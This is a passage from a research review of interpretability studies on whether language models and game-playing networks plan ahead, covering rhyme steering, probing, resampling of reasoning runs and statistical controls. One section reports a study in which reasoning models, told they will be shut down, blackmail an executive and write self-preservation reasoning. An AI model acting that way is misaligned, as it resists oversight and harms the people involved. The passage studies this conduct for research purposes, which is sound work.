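However, the last word of a couplet is unusually easy to predict from text the model has already read. If the model copies the sound of "fright" to the line break, a probe can learn that couplets with this sound often end in "night", even if the model never uses the copied sound.

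Patching tests for that use. Ma and Rui copied activations from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and counted how many of the completions rhymed with "fear". They did this for 14 models, with 20 completions for each of the five pairs. The table gives the results for four of the models when they replaced the activations in every layer at one position:

| Model | New rhyme after patching the rhyme word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
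|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In the ten models not shown, patching the line break produced the new rhyme at most 7% of the time, so these models also seem not to use the copy at that position.

Patching one layer at a time shows where Gemma-3-27B differs. Up to about layer 30, replacing the activation at the rhyme word changes the rhyme. After that, the effect there drops sharply and the effect at the line break rises, reaching 63% at layer 33. The rate varied from 40% to 90% across the five pairs, so the 63% figure is uncertain, but the shift occurred in all five.

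Five attention heads seem to carry information about the rhyme from the rhyme word to the line break. To isolate their effect, Ma and Rui first ran the "fright" prompt with only the activation at the rhyme word replaced, and recorded the heads' outputs at the line break. They then inserted those outputs into an otherwise normal "fright" run, and 57% of the completions used the new rhyme. This is about 90% of the 63% they got by replacing the whole activation at the line break in the best layer. Using random sets of heads instead had no effect.

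The 90% is a ratio of two success rates from the same five pairs, and its confidence interval extends past 100%. In a simpler version, where Ma and Rui took the heads' outputs directly from the "fear" run, five heads gave 46%, while one, two or three gave almost nothing. In the stricter version, adding more heads lowered the rate, which was 32% with fifteen. They found a small group of heads that is enough to redirect the rhyme in these prompts, but the group might be different for other rhymes.

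Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) add two qualifications in *What's the plan?*. They found a second open model, Gemma2 9B, whose rhymes they could change at the line break. This doesn't conflict with Ma and Rui's results, because Ma and Rui tested no Gemma2 models. Maar and colleagues also found that Gemma3 27B still prepared for the rhyme and rhymed well when they prevented the second line from attending to either the line break or the rhyme word. Only blocking both caused serious failure. Gemma3 27B can therefore use the line break to produce the rhyme, but doesn't need it.

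Ma and Rui scored only whether the last word rhymed. A model would pass their test if it represented the sound "-ight" at the line break, didn't use it for most of the next line, and then picked any suitable word at the end.

### Does the line lead up to the rhyme?

Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, and concluded that all of them plan. They steered each model from one rhyme to another with an average difference. To get from "-ing" to "-ight", for example, they added

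s = 1.5 · (average *h* over lines ending in "-ight" − average *h* over lines ending in "-ing")

to the activation *h* at a single position. Each average came from 85 lines, which should remove most of what is peculiar to any one of them. At the last word of the first line, steering worked in every model.

The new rhyme alone is weak evidence of planning. Making the activation for "wing" resemble the one for "light" is much like changing the first line, so a model that looks back for the rhyme only when it reaches the last word would also produce the new rhyme.

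In the second, more informative test, each model saw the second line of a finished couplet with its last word removed, and had to complete it without the first line. One line was "And stood for years, enduring every", which had originally ended in "trick" to rhyme with "brick". All 23 models returned to the original rhyme more often than chance, so the words before it must have led towards that rhyme.

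A shared subject could produce the same result without planning. First lines ending in "-ight" are probably often about night and light, so a second line on the same subject will tend to end in those words. But the rates were almost as high for second lines that the models wrote while steered from the first line's rhyme to a different one. The subject of the first line can't explain that, although the steering vector may carry some of the meaning of words like "night".

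Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion about couplets. They require a representation of a later word or concept to meet two conditions:

- Forward planning: it causes the model to produce that word or concept at least two tokens later.
- Backward planning: it also causes the model to write a context that makes room for it.

They studied five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on 985 first lines. The largest model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. To change a rhyme, they suppressed the features for its sound at the end of the first line and strengthened the features for another. The larger models then produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which meets the forward condition.

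To test the backward condition, they removed the last word from the steered line and from the original line, and had the model complete both while still steering it towards the new rhyme. If the model had chosen the earlier words of the steered line to set up that rhyme, it should have produced the rhyme more often when completing that line, but it did so about equally often with both.

This test can miss weak preparation. Because the steering stays on, the model can get the new rhyme from the end of the first line, whatever words come in between. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the wording of the second line could indicate the rhyme. Their test is therefore more sensitive, and the two results for Qwen models are compatible if the preparation is slight or happens late.

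Some evidence suggests that models plan the rhyme late in the line. In the Qwen models, features that mark the approaching end of a line make the model retrieve the rhyme from earlier text. In a small minority of couplets, the larger models also had features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" before the phrase "in the night". Gemma2 9B has two attention heads that attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they usually influence the next word only towards the end of the second line. In four examples, copying the output of these two heads from a steered run recovered 59–93% of the steering's effect on how the line continued.

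The models may also be preparing for a sound without having chosen the word. When Maar and colleagues steered towards a single word, "light" or "night", the probability of that word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B, a smaller effect than they got by steering towards whole rhyme families. The target in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the word "rabbit", is more specific than any in most of these open models.

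### "An" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen found clearer backward planning over a single word. In sentences about occupations, Qwen-3 14B chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest models always chose "a". The 14B model has features for "accountant" that are active before it writes the article. Setting such features to zero lowered the probability of "an". Multiplying them by five in examples where a model had failed raised it sharply, even in the 4B and 8B models, while random features did not produce this improvement. These changes had hardly any effect in sentences that needed "a", presumably because "a" is the default.

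Part of the "accountant" feature's influence on "an" must pass through other features, such as ones that promote "a" or "an". The two words often occur together, so the feature could instead promote "an" directly. To check, Hanna and Ameisen changed the feature but held all others at their normal values, and the effects became much weaker.

One could also argue that "an accountant" is a single unit for the model, like a long word in two pieces. A second task addresses this objection. In it, the number of dogs falls from five to one, and the model must write "there is 1". A verb and a number are less plausible as a unit. Some smaller models computed the number correctly but still wrote "there are 1 dog", so computing the later word doesn't guarantee that a model uses it to choose the earlier one.

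Maar and colleagues added a useful control to a similar task. They asked Gemma3 27B how many keys are left if 4 of 7 are lost, and steered it at the question mark from the answer 3 towards 1. The model then wrote "is" in 93% of completions and "1" in 58%. When the researchers typed "is" into the prompt without steering, the model never wrote "1", so the steering must have changed the number directly, not only through the verb. This example is among their most successful, and steering had less effect on most of the other questions.

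### Planning and improvising in code

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) try to classify individual predictions. They use features from a sparse autoencoder and call a feature a plan for a later token, the target, if it passes two tests. First, the target must be among the tokens the feature promotes most strongly. Second, suppressing the feature must change the next token, change at least one token on the way to the target, and remove the target from the output.

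The researchers also tried the carrot couplet on Gemma-2-2B, and the model ended the second line with "a crunchy habit". No feature passed both tests. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, where the model combined clues about sound and about compulsion ("had to grab"). The researchers concluded that the model improvised.

They then applied the method to 60 short programming tasks that the instruction-tuned version of the model could solve. It classified 24 of them, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. In one of the 13, the program had to sort pairs by their second element, which has the index 1 in Python. Just before the model wrote the comma after the list's name, a feature was already promoting the "1" that would come 8 tokens later. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of adding the instruction to sort by that element.

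The three changes in the second test are not independent. Once the model has closed the bracket, the rest of the line has to be different, and there is no place for the "1". Any intervention that changes the code early will tend to remove a particular token later. The first test limits this problem, but the digits 1 and 2 are common in code, and the researchers admit that some features passed even though the target was the only relevant token among the ten that each promoted most. Suppressing equally strong features that promote other tokens and also change the next token would show how often the target disappears by accident.

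The base model, the version before instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. On one task, it had features for two rival continuations, and suppressing the features for the wrong one led it to the correct formula. Nainani and colleagues infer that instruction tuning does more to improve the model's choice between plans than to create its ability to plan. This evidence is only suggestive, since there were just 13 planned tasks and they may have been harder than the improvised ones.

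The four sets of criteria lead to different verdicts on couplets:

| Study | What a model must do to pass | Models | Result for couplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Rui | Change its rhyme when its activation at the line break changes | 14 Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models | Only Gemma-3-27B passes |
| Maar and colleagues | Change its rhyme under steering, and write lines that lead back to the rhyme | 23 models, 1B to 32B | All pass, small models weakly |
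| Hanna and Ameisen | Represent a later word or concept that causes both the ending and a context that suits it | 5 Qwen-3 models, 0.6B to 14B | Larger models pass the first half |
| Nainani and colleagues | Have a feature for one specific later token that also changes the tokens before it | Gemma-2-2B | Fails on the one couplet tested |

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of planning. A model that stores only the sound of a rhyme can pass Ma and Rui's test but not the one that requires a specific token. A model that retrieves the rhyme sound from the first line only when it is halfway through the second can pass Maar and colleagues' test, even though it shows no sign of planning at the line break. The main factual dispute is whether Qwen models adapt the words before a rhyme, and running both tests on the same couplets could settle it.

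### From one word to several actions

In *Unlocking the Future*, Men, Cao and colleagues (2024) examined a sequence of decisions rather than a single target such as a rhyme. They used Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of coloured blocks, and trained Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7B to complete plans such as "pick up white, stack white on the table, pick up gray, stack gray on black" by filling in each missing block or place. On the hardest puzzles, with six blocks and six steps, the models completed 61% and 63% of the plans correctly. The researchers then selected 400 correct plans and trained probes to predict later steps from the activations at earlier ones.

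At the first step, a probe predicted the sixth step with 51% accuracy, compared with about 17% for guessing among six colours. Accuracy was higher for nearer steps, and Men and colleagues conclude that the models store a few decisions in advance. Six steps make only three block moves, since picking up a block and putting it down count as separate steps.

The 51% is less impressive than it looks because it rests on about 80 examples, the held-out fifth of 400 plans, with a margin of error of roughly 11 points. It is also the highest result from several probes. The prompt contains both the starting position and the goal. In the example above, gray on black is the only stack in the goal that doesn't already exist at the start, so comparing the two is enough to identify the last step without working out the earlier ones. Men and colleagues report no baseline like those in the chess and Sokoban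 studies, so we can't tell how much of the plan the models had worked out.

Their causal test doesn't fill the gap. They hid the blocks named in all earlier steps from the model's attention and then revealed one step at a time. In Vicuna-7B, revealing the second step raised the probability of the correct answer at the sixth step by 0.24. They take this as evidence that the model prepares for more than the next step. But earlier steps also record where the blocks are now, and a model that considered only the next step would need to know that too. A better test would change the information about the sixth step in the activations at the first step, leave the text unchanged, and check whether the model picks up a different block.

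The interventions therefore target anything from the word after next to the end of a line of verse or code, about 8 tokens ahead, and each concerns a single later word, number or sound. Even in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the best case, the researchers found "rabbit" at the line break but not "like a starving", words the model seems to choose along the way because they suit the target. The Sokoban network represents much more of its future, with a direction for each square along a route.

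An experimenter looking for a sequence of decisions in a language model would need at least two later choices that can be edited separately. A four-line stanza with alternating rhymes would provide them, since the model could prepare both rhyme sounds before writing the third line. If changing one sound left the other intact, and each affected the words leading up to it, the model would have planned two things in order. The open models in these studies have at most 70 billion parameters, and planning generally increased with size, so larger models may already plan this way. Models that write out their reasoning can also keep a plan in the text, where researchers can study it by resampling.

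## What do branching runs of language-model agents reveal?

A model that reasons in writing leaves a record of its steps, so researchers can restart it from any of them. To branch a run at step 13, they keep the first 12 steps word for word and let the model continue many times. One set of continuations keeps the original step 13, while in the other the model writes a new step 13 or the researchers supply one. The two sets give paired trajectories in the strict sense, although most studies compare only how they end.

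Suppose that 70 of 100 continuations succeed with the original step and 40 of 100 after its replacement. The difference is 30 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(0.7 · 0.3/100 + 0.4 · 0.6/100) ≈ 0.067

The 95% confidence interval is therefore about 30 ± 13 points, or 17 to 43. With only 20 continuations on each side, the same percentages would give an interval from about 1 to 59. Long runs also produce more false positives. If none of a run's 144 steps matters, testing each at the 5% level will still make about seven look decisive.

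### Single words that change the answer

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, branched GPT-3.5's answers at every token. At each position they took up to ten next tokens that each had a probability of at least 5%, and sampled 30 continuations from each. This used about a million tokens per answer, so they studied only about 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

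They then looked for points where the distribution of final answers shifted abruptly and stayed shifted. They found at least one such point in 63% of answers to a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, 43% of answers to exam questions, and about 30% of answers to two sets of mathematics problems and one set of trivia questions. They found none in a coin-flipping task.

In one trivia question, the model had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The right answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common outcome until the model began to write the name. After it wrote "Mia", the continuations settled on Mia Sara, who was born in a different year. The decisive token here is part of the wrong answer, but other decisive tokens look harmless. In a word problem about electricity, the most common answer was wrong either way, but it was $3,528 if the model opened a bracket after "weekly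 consumption" and $504 if it wrote "by" instead.

Bigelow and colleagues suggest that unexpected forks like this may mean that the model has no planned answer and forms one only as it writes. A fork does show that the outcome was not yet fixed. But the model may have planned two outcomes, each tied to a different word, with chance determining which word came next. Bigelow and colleagues mention this possibility too, and in chess, Cruz found fragments of two lines of play in Leela's activations when its probability was split between them.

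Some of the forks could also be sampling noise. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis with 200 continuations per option, using two 8-billion-parameter models and 100 exam questions. The mix of answers fluctuated at almost every position when there were few samples, but with hundreds it was mostly flat or drifted slowly, apart from a few sharp jumps. The noise shrank almost exactly in proportion to 1/√S, where S is the number of continuations, so halving the noise takes four times as many continuations. So the sharp forks are real, but a curve drawn from 20 or 30 samples will show too many of them.

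### Sentences that set the course

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, branched at sentences instead of tokens. They chose ten mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each, averaging 144 sentences. They sampled 100 continuations at each sentence until the answer was practically settled.

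They measure a sentence's importance by how much the distribution of answers changes without it:

importance = Σ_a p(a | replaced) · ln( p(a | replaced) / p(a | original) )

In the earlier example, with success and failure as the only outcomes, this is 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.7) + 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.3), or about 0.19. It would be zero if the replacement made no difference.

A resampled sentence is often a paraphrase of the original, so the researchers count only replacements whose similarity to the original is below the median. This discards about half of them overall. If 50 of our 100 replacements remained and 40% of those succeeded, the margin of error would grow from 13 to 16 points. The researchers warn that the estimates become unreliable when fewer than about ten replacements remain.

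Sentences that stated a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work mattered more than calculations and recalled facts. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and has it answer immediately, gives the opposite ranking. Calculations look most important under that method because the answer depends on them. In resampled runs, however, the model usually did the calculation anyway once it had chosen an approach. The same pattern appeared in an 8-billion-parameter model.

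In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasons that five digits at four bits each make 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 needs only three bits. Its chances of a correct answer decline from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rise sharply in sentence 13, where it sets out to convert the number to decimal. The conversion gives 419,430, which leads to the right answer, 19. Making the model answer immediately after sentence 13 would not show that sentence's importance, because the model has not done the conversion yet.

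A sentence can also change which sentences follow. In a problem about page numbers, the plan to "Count the number of 4's in the units place" increased by 39 percentage points the probability of a later sentence that began the count. This is direct evidence that a written plan guides later steps, but it doesn't show that the model had the plan in its activations before writing it down.

Bogdan and colleagues also found attention heads in which attention from later sentences concentrates on a few earlier ones, usually plans, doubts and checks. Sentences that received more of this attention tended to have more influence on later sentences, as measured by resampling, but the correlation was only 0.22. Removing 512 of these heads, out of 1,920 in the model, lowered accuracy from 64% to 28%, while removing 512 other heads from the same layers lowered it to 37%.

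In another experiment, they blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how the predictions for each later sentence changed. The results agreed with resampling in 19 of the 20 solutions, but the average correlation was again weak, at 0.20. All this evidence concerns how later sentences draw on earlier ones. Look-ahead would require the model to have information about sentence 34 when it writes sentence 13, and that information would have to affect what it writes.

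### Ideas that return after deletion

Replacing a sentence may achieve little if the same point appears two sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled until the idea no longer reappeared, and called the number of attempts the idea's resilience. They tested four reasoning models in a fictional office scenario in which the model reads that an executive will shut it down and is having an affair. For each model, they took 20 runs that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 continuations per sentence.

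Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after one to four attempts. Their importance, by the same kind of measure as before, was only about 0.001 to 0.003, comparable to moving a 50% chance by two to four percentage points. Sentences in which the model planned the threat mattered more. Macar and colleagues infer that the talk of survival is mostly rationalisation, but they stress that the test can't detect a motive the model never writes down.

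The measured importance of planning sentences may come partly from how continuations are selected. To measure the effect of an idea's absence, the analysis includes only continuations in which the idea never comes back, a criterion that depends on what happens after the branch. A model that ends up blackmailing someone will usually write down the threat at some point, so this selection tends to remove continuations that end in blackmail.

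They also compared handwritten replacement sentences with ones resampled from the model at the same point in the text. Sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern changed the outcome much more when they were resampled. Handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the next few lines in 24.5% of the blackmail cases, compared with 11.4% for resampled ones. A branch that starts with an unnatural sentence may mostly measure how the model recovers from it.

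Some influences have no single branch point. One study used 40 exam questions on which a hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", pushed a model towards a wrong answer. For each question, the researchers picked one run that never mentioned the hint, copied its reasoning sentence by sentence into a prompt without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations after each addition. The reasoning as a whole changed the answer, but the share of continuations that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually, so a search for one decisive sentence would have found little.

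### Agents that succeed and agents that fail

Agents interact with an environment, so branching their runs requires restoring the environment as well as the text. This takes substantial resources, so many researchers instead compare finished runs that succeeded with ones that failed.

Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Understanding*, use branching to label steps in an agent's runs. Their agent, a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, carries out science experiments and household chores in two text-based simulators. They sample several continuations from each step and average the final rewards. A calibration procedure then labels the step "success" or "failure" if its average is typical of that group and untypical of the other. They then train a linear probe for each layer and step number to predict the label from the activation at the last token.

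The probes were 83–100% accurate on familiar science tasks and 60–95% accurate on household tasks. But the test sets seem to be very small, perhaps because ambiguous steps receive no label. All the household accuracies are multiples of 5%, as they would be with 20 examples.

The probes compare activations from different tasks, grouped by label, although the continuations used for labelling share a branch point. At step 2 the probes for science tasks were already 100% accurate, even though the agent's first response is always just "OK". At that stage a probe may only be detecting which tasks this agent tends to fail. Even a probe that detected more than this would be reading something like a value, not the agent's upcoming actions. Steering along the success direction at step 3 improved accuracy by 1.1%.

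*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines 6,400 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of negotiation and betrayal, from two training runs of a large Qwen3 model. One run improved and the other stalled. The researchers ran the transcripts through another model, Gemma 3, and used a sparse autoencoder to find features that changed over training. One feature, which tracked correct use of the command that ends a phase of the game, separated the two runs at batch 6, before their rewards diverged at batch 9.

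The main comparisons are between early and late training and between the two runs. Only an appendix compares high- and low-reward games, and a similar share of the resulting hypotheses passed their tests. The games come in groups of 16 with the same starting conditions and the same random seed for the other players, so each group shares a root but no later branch point. The analysis pools the groups instead of comparing games within them. The features come from Gemma, not the player, so they describe what the player wrote and did rather than what it computed.

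To test whether the hypotheses were useful, Yan and colleagues added ten of them to the instructions of an untrained player. Its average score rose from 38.20 to 43.65. They report a t statistic of 2.91 (p = 0.006), but they describe ten games per condition, and their means and spreads produce that figure only with 20. With ten games, t would be about 2.06 and p just above 0.05.

*TraceGraph* (Nian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) aligns runs by what an observer could record at each step, such as the tool, the type of command, the file and any error message, rather than by activations. It links similar steps from 7,329 runs by five models into one map per task. Two runs can therefore meet at a similar state after different histories, but they share only the task. The map's regions are defined by the runs' outcomes, with "cores" visited mostly by successful runs and "traps" mostly by failed ones.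 A trap isn't necessarily a mistake, since annotators judged 36% of the traps they examined to be exploration.

Their follow-up experiment does have a true branch point. On tasks that require fixing bugs in real software, they watched for states that resembled known traps, saved the workspace and conversation, and continued from each saved state in different ways. Across 616 such states, agents fixed 40.4% of the bugs when left alone and 43.5% with more randomness in their choices (p = 0.016). They fixed 42.9% when given a note urging them to re-read the evidence, an improvement that could be chance (p = 0.064).

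Starting both continuations from the same saved state makes the comparison much more precise, because easy and hard bugs affect both sides equally. If the 40.4% and 43.5% had come from two unrelated sets of 616 bugs, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.8 points, and a gain of 3.1 points could easily be due to chance. The result is still an average over many states, so we can't use it to identify which individual states were decisive.

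### Decisive steps and planned steps

A step is decisive if changing it changes the likely outcome, and planned if the model represented it, or what it would lead to, before taking it. Resampling measures only whether a step is decisive.

The importance that resampling gives a step doesn't show whether the agent planned it. For example, an agent might have to find a bug in one of two files with no clue which. It opens the first file and finds the bug. Continuations from that step succeed 70% of the time. Those that open the other file first succeed only 40% of the time, because they run out of time more often. The step affects the outcome, but the agent didn't foresee that it would. Another agent might plan to run the tests after editing a file. If we delete that step, it runs them two steps later and the outcome is the same, so resampling would give the step almost no importance even though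 the agent planned it.

As in chess, testing for a plan requires an activation that both branches share, here *h* at the last token before the step begins. The test is whether *h* can be used to predict what follows *each* candidate step. It can't be used to predict which step random sampling will pick, only how likely each one is, and the model already outputs those probabilities. In the worked example, a probe given *h* and the two candidate steps should predict success rates near 70% and 40%, and its predictions should also hold at branch points it was not trained on. That would show that *h* contains an estimate of value. To show that *h* contains a plan, the probe should also predict particular later actions on each branch. Before sentence 13 of the binary-digits problem, for example, it should predict that converting to decimal will lead to taking a logarithm about twenty sentences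 later.

Sampling noise limits how well a probe can predict the measured differences between branches. If the true differences had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across many branch points, and each measurement had a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, even a perfect probe could explain only 0.10²/(0.10² + 0.067²), or about 69%, of the variance in the measured differences.

The probe also has to outperform a strong language model that reads the same text. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), hidden states after 48 tokens of reasoning predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUC of about 0.76, compared with 0.64 for a simple classifier that used the words of the prompt and the reasoning so far. But a fine-tuned language model reading the text did about as well as the hidden states across questions. The hidden states were still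 predictive when comparing two answers to the same question, which rules out differences in difficulty between questions. However, the two answers could already contain different text by then, so this result does not show that hidden states predict success before a branch. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Afzal and colleagues that probes can predict whether a chain of reasoning will succeed. That finding would need the same comparison with a model that reads the text.

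*Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (2025) provides some evidence about options the model didn't take. Zur, Geiger and colleagues used activations during reasoning to predict and control a model's uncertainty, and found that steering worked best where the outcome was still uncertain. Part of this effect may be arithmetic, since the same change in log odds moves a probability near 50% much further than one near 95%.

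*Before the Choice* (2026) reports that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) found information about correct continuations that the model had not used, but warns that such a signal has several possible sources. The model may have worked out the consequences of each option, its activations may only describe how the environment is connected, or the probe may have learned to reconstruct the alternatives itself.

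Editing *h*, as in the test proposed for the knight puzzle, could help separate these. If the edit makes the predicted consequences of one option worse, a model that looks ahead should become less likely to choose that option. The edit has to target the later consequences, because an edit that acts directly on the next step would change the choice whether or not the model had looked ahead.

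## What besides a plan can make paired trajectories differ?

An agent without a plan will still produce different activations on two trajectories once their states differ. In the knight puzzle, after Black captures the sacrificed knight, White has less material, the h-file is open, the black king is in danger and White is winning. None of this is true if White makes a quiet king move and Black replies. Any of these facts could account for the activation difference δ_t, even in a network that only evaluates the current board.

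### The chosen line is usually the better one

If an agent chooses well, the chosen line leads to better positions than the rejected one, so any direction in the activations that tracks winning chances will separate the two. Suppose one number in each activation is the network's estimate of White's winning chances, and White is to move in every position:

| Pair | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
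|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.55 | +0.25 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.40 | +0.22 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.10 | +0.25 |

A probe that reads only this number sorts all three pairs correctly, although the number contains nothing about any particular later move.

Schut and colleagues select pairs in a way that favours a gap in value between the two lines. In their preprint, the lines must differ by at least 0.20 in value, 10% in visits, or both. AlphaZero's value runs from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, so 0.20 corresponds to a tenth of a point per game. A pair can qualify on visits alone, but when the values differ, a vector for "White is doing well" may be enough to separate the lines.

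The obvious control is to match the pairs on value. A researcher would look for two lines from the same root whose values differ by less than, say, 0.02, but in which White does different things, such as attacking the king in one and advancing a pawn on the other side of the board in the other. "Chosen" and "rejected" then mean little, so the labels would have to describe what happens in each line. Such labels also suit the question better, because a plan concerns which actions come next, not how good they are. Nobody has yet published a comparison of whole chess lines matched this way. Poupart's classifier barely beat chance even with value differences left in the data.

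Jenner and colleagues used a partial version of this control for their edited boards. They discarded edits that raised the gap between Leela's winning and losing chances by more than 0.1, because these often worked by making some other move extremely good, such as by putting Black's queen where White could take it.

Separate training runs of one program could also supply matched pairs. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* examines a well-known opening position in which Black can move a knight or a pawn, and many experts consider the two moves equally good. In two of four training runs, the network strongly favored the knight move (92.8% and 88.9%, against 2.0% and 4.6% for the pawn move). In the other two, it strongly favored the pawn move (89.2% and 85.8%, against 5.5% and 7.7% for the knight move). The same two lines would therefore get opposite labels in different networks. A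 direction that detects material or piece placement should rank the lines the same way in every network, while one that tracks the network's preference should reverse. This comparison would still not separate a plan from the network's estimate of which line is better.

Matching on value can remove some of a plan's effects, because a network may use look-ahead to estimate value, in which case the value already reflects the outcome of its plan. The same study trained a linear probe on AlphaZero's activations to predict the score that Stockfish's evaluation function gives a position. In 12 of the cases with the largest errors, the probe was more favourable to White than Stockfish was, and in all 12 White could recapture the black queen in an exchange already under way. The study suggests that AlphaZero's network has to anticipate such recaptures, while Stockfish handles them in its search. A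 difference that survives matching is therefore good evidence that value isn't responsible for it. If a difference disappears, a plan may still have caused it, since matching can remove the plan's effects too.

### One capture changes every later step

A difference between paired trajectories can persist at every depth without a plan, because each position in a line inherits most of its features from the one before. Suppose the chosen line wins a pawn on the first move and nobody captures anything in the next four. White has the extra pawn in all five positions, so a vector that only counts pawns satisfies the constraint at all five depths, which together amount to one piece of evidence. Black's missing pawn also opens paths for other pieces, which changes their mobility and the threats they make.

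This confound overlaps with the previous one. When *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* predicted AlphaZero's value from six of Stockfish's measures, material mattered early in training, and mobility, king safety and threats gained influence later. Matching pairs on value will therefore tend to reduce differences in material, but not reliably, because better-placed pieces can make up for a missing pawn. Comparing only lines with the same captures, after any exchange is complete, would be stricter. In the 12 positions where the queen was about to be captured, counting the pieces would have given a misleading material balance.

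A more general control compares two *rejected* lines from the same root. Their boards also diverge with each move, but the agent chose neither line. If activations at depth 5 are 10 apart between the chosen line and a rejected line, and 9 apart between two rejected lines, most of the distance of 10 comes from the divergence between any two games.

The same control can test whether a direction is specific to the chosen plan. For example, the chosen line might have a value of 0.5 and two rejected lines values of 0.3 and 0.1. If the direction separates the two rejected lines as reliably as it separates the chosen line from the 0.3 line, it probably tracks value or something correlated with it. A direction specific to the chosen plan should separate the chosen line from the 0.3 line but not the two rejected lines from each other. So far, this control has only been proposed for the chess studies.

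A result from robotics shows why differences between runs should not be judged against a baseline of zero. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) reports repeated tests of trained planning systems in which only the planner's random seed changed. On one task, the success rate ranged from 58% to 84%, so a comparison of two single runs could easily show a ten-point gain without any real improvement. The paper also compares the training method under study with a matched control. The average differences in success on three tasks were −1.33, +0.22 and +0.89 points, and all three confidence intervals included zero.

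### With enough dimensions, any pair fits

Even if the two lines differed only by chance, some vector would almost certainly separate them. Let δ_1, …, δ_n be activation differences of *d* numbers each. If they are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, then some vector *v* gives all of them a positive score. They can be linearly independent only if n ≤ d.

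To see why, stack the differences as the rows of a matrix *D*. For any list *x* of *n* numbers that are not all zero,

xᵀDDᵀx = ‖Dᵀx‖² > 0

because Dᵀx is a weighted sum of the differences, and independence means that such a sum can't be zero. The square matrix DDᵀ therefore has an inverse. Now choose any list *y* of *n* scores and set

v = Dᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹y

Then Dv = DDᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹y = y, so each difference gets the score we chose for it. If every entry of *y* is 1, all the scores have the same sign.

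The proof never uses the fact that one line was better than the other, so scrambled labels can be fit as well as correct ones. Take δ_1 = (2, −1) and δ_2 = (−1, 1), which point in nearly opposite directions. The vector v = (2, 3) gives both a score of 1. If we swap the labels of the second pair, so that its rejected line counts as chosen, we need scores of 1 and −1, which v = (0, −1) gives.

In Schut and colleagues' method, a ten-move line with rejected lines branching off at the root and after each of the first five moves gives 10 + 9 + 8 + 7 + 6 + 5 = 45 differences. An activation at layer 19 has 16,384 numbers, but the activations for positions in AlphaZero's games span only 8,269 independent directions, which is still far more than 45. A perfect fit to one set of lines is therefore no evidence that the vector means anything.

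The vector's small number of nonzero entries isn't evidence of a plan either. With a margin such as v·δ_t ≥ 1, minimising the L1 norm is a linear program that always has an optimal solution with at most one nonzero entry per constraint. The arithmetic therefore produces a vector that uses only 45 of 16,384 numbers whatever the lines contain, even though such a vector looks like a selective concept. Layer 20 has only 64 numbers, so the guarantee ends at 64 differences. A single vector that ordered several hundred differences correctly there would be harder to dismiss.

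The useful evidence comes from games that weren't used to fit *v*. A vector fitted to noise should be right about half the time on new pairs. To check this, a researcher can swap the labels of randomly chosen pairs, refit *v* and test it on the same held-out games. If the refitted vector beats 50% by more than chance would explain, information has leaked from the training games into the test. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* includes a similar baseline for single positions, and its probes for random labels scored zero at every layer and stage of training.

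Testing on held-out games rules out overfitting but not the confounds above, because a vector that represents winning chances or extra pawns will also work very well in new games.

### What control tasks and untrained networks add

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed a related check for probes of language models. They gave each input a random label and trained a second probe to predict it. Since the labels are arbitrary, they reasoned, the probe can only succeed by learning them itself. The measure is

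selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If a probe gets 90% on the real task and 85% on the control, most of its success may come from its own capacity to memorise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still describes the method this way. In part-of-speech labelling, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes and bilinear probes, like the one used to read Leela's 3rd move, were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

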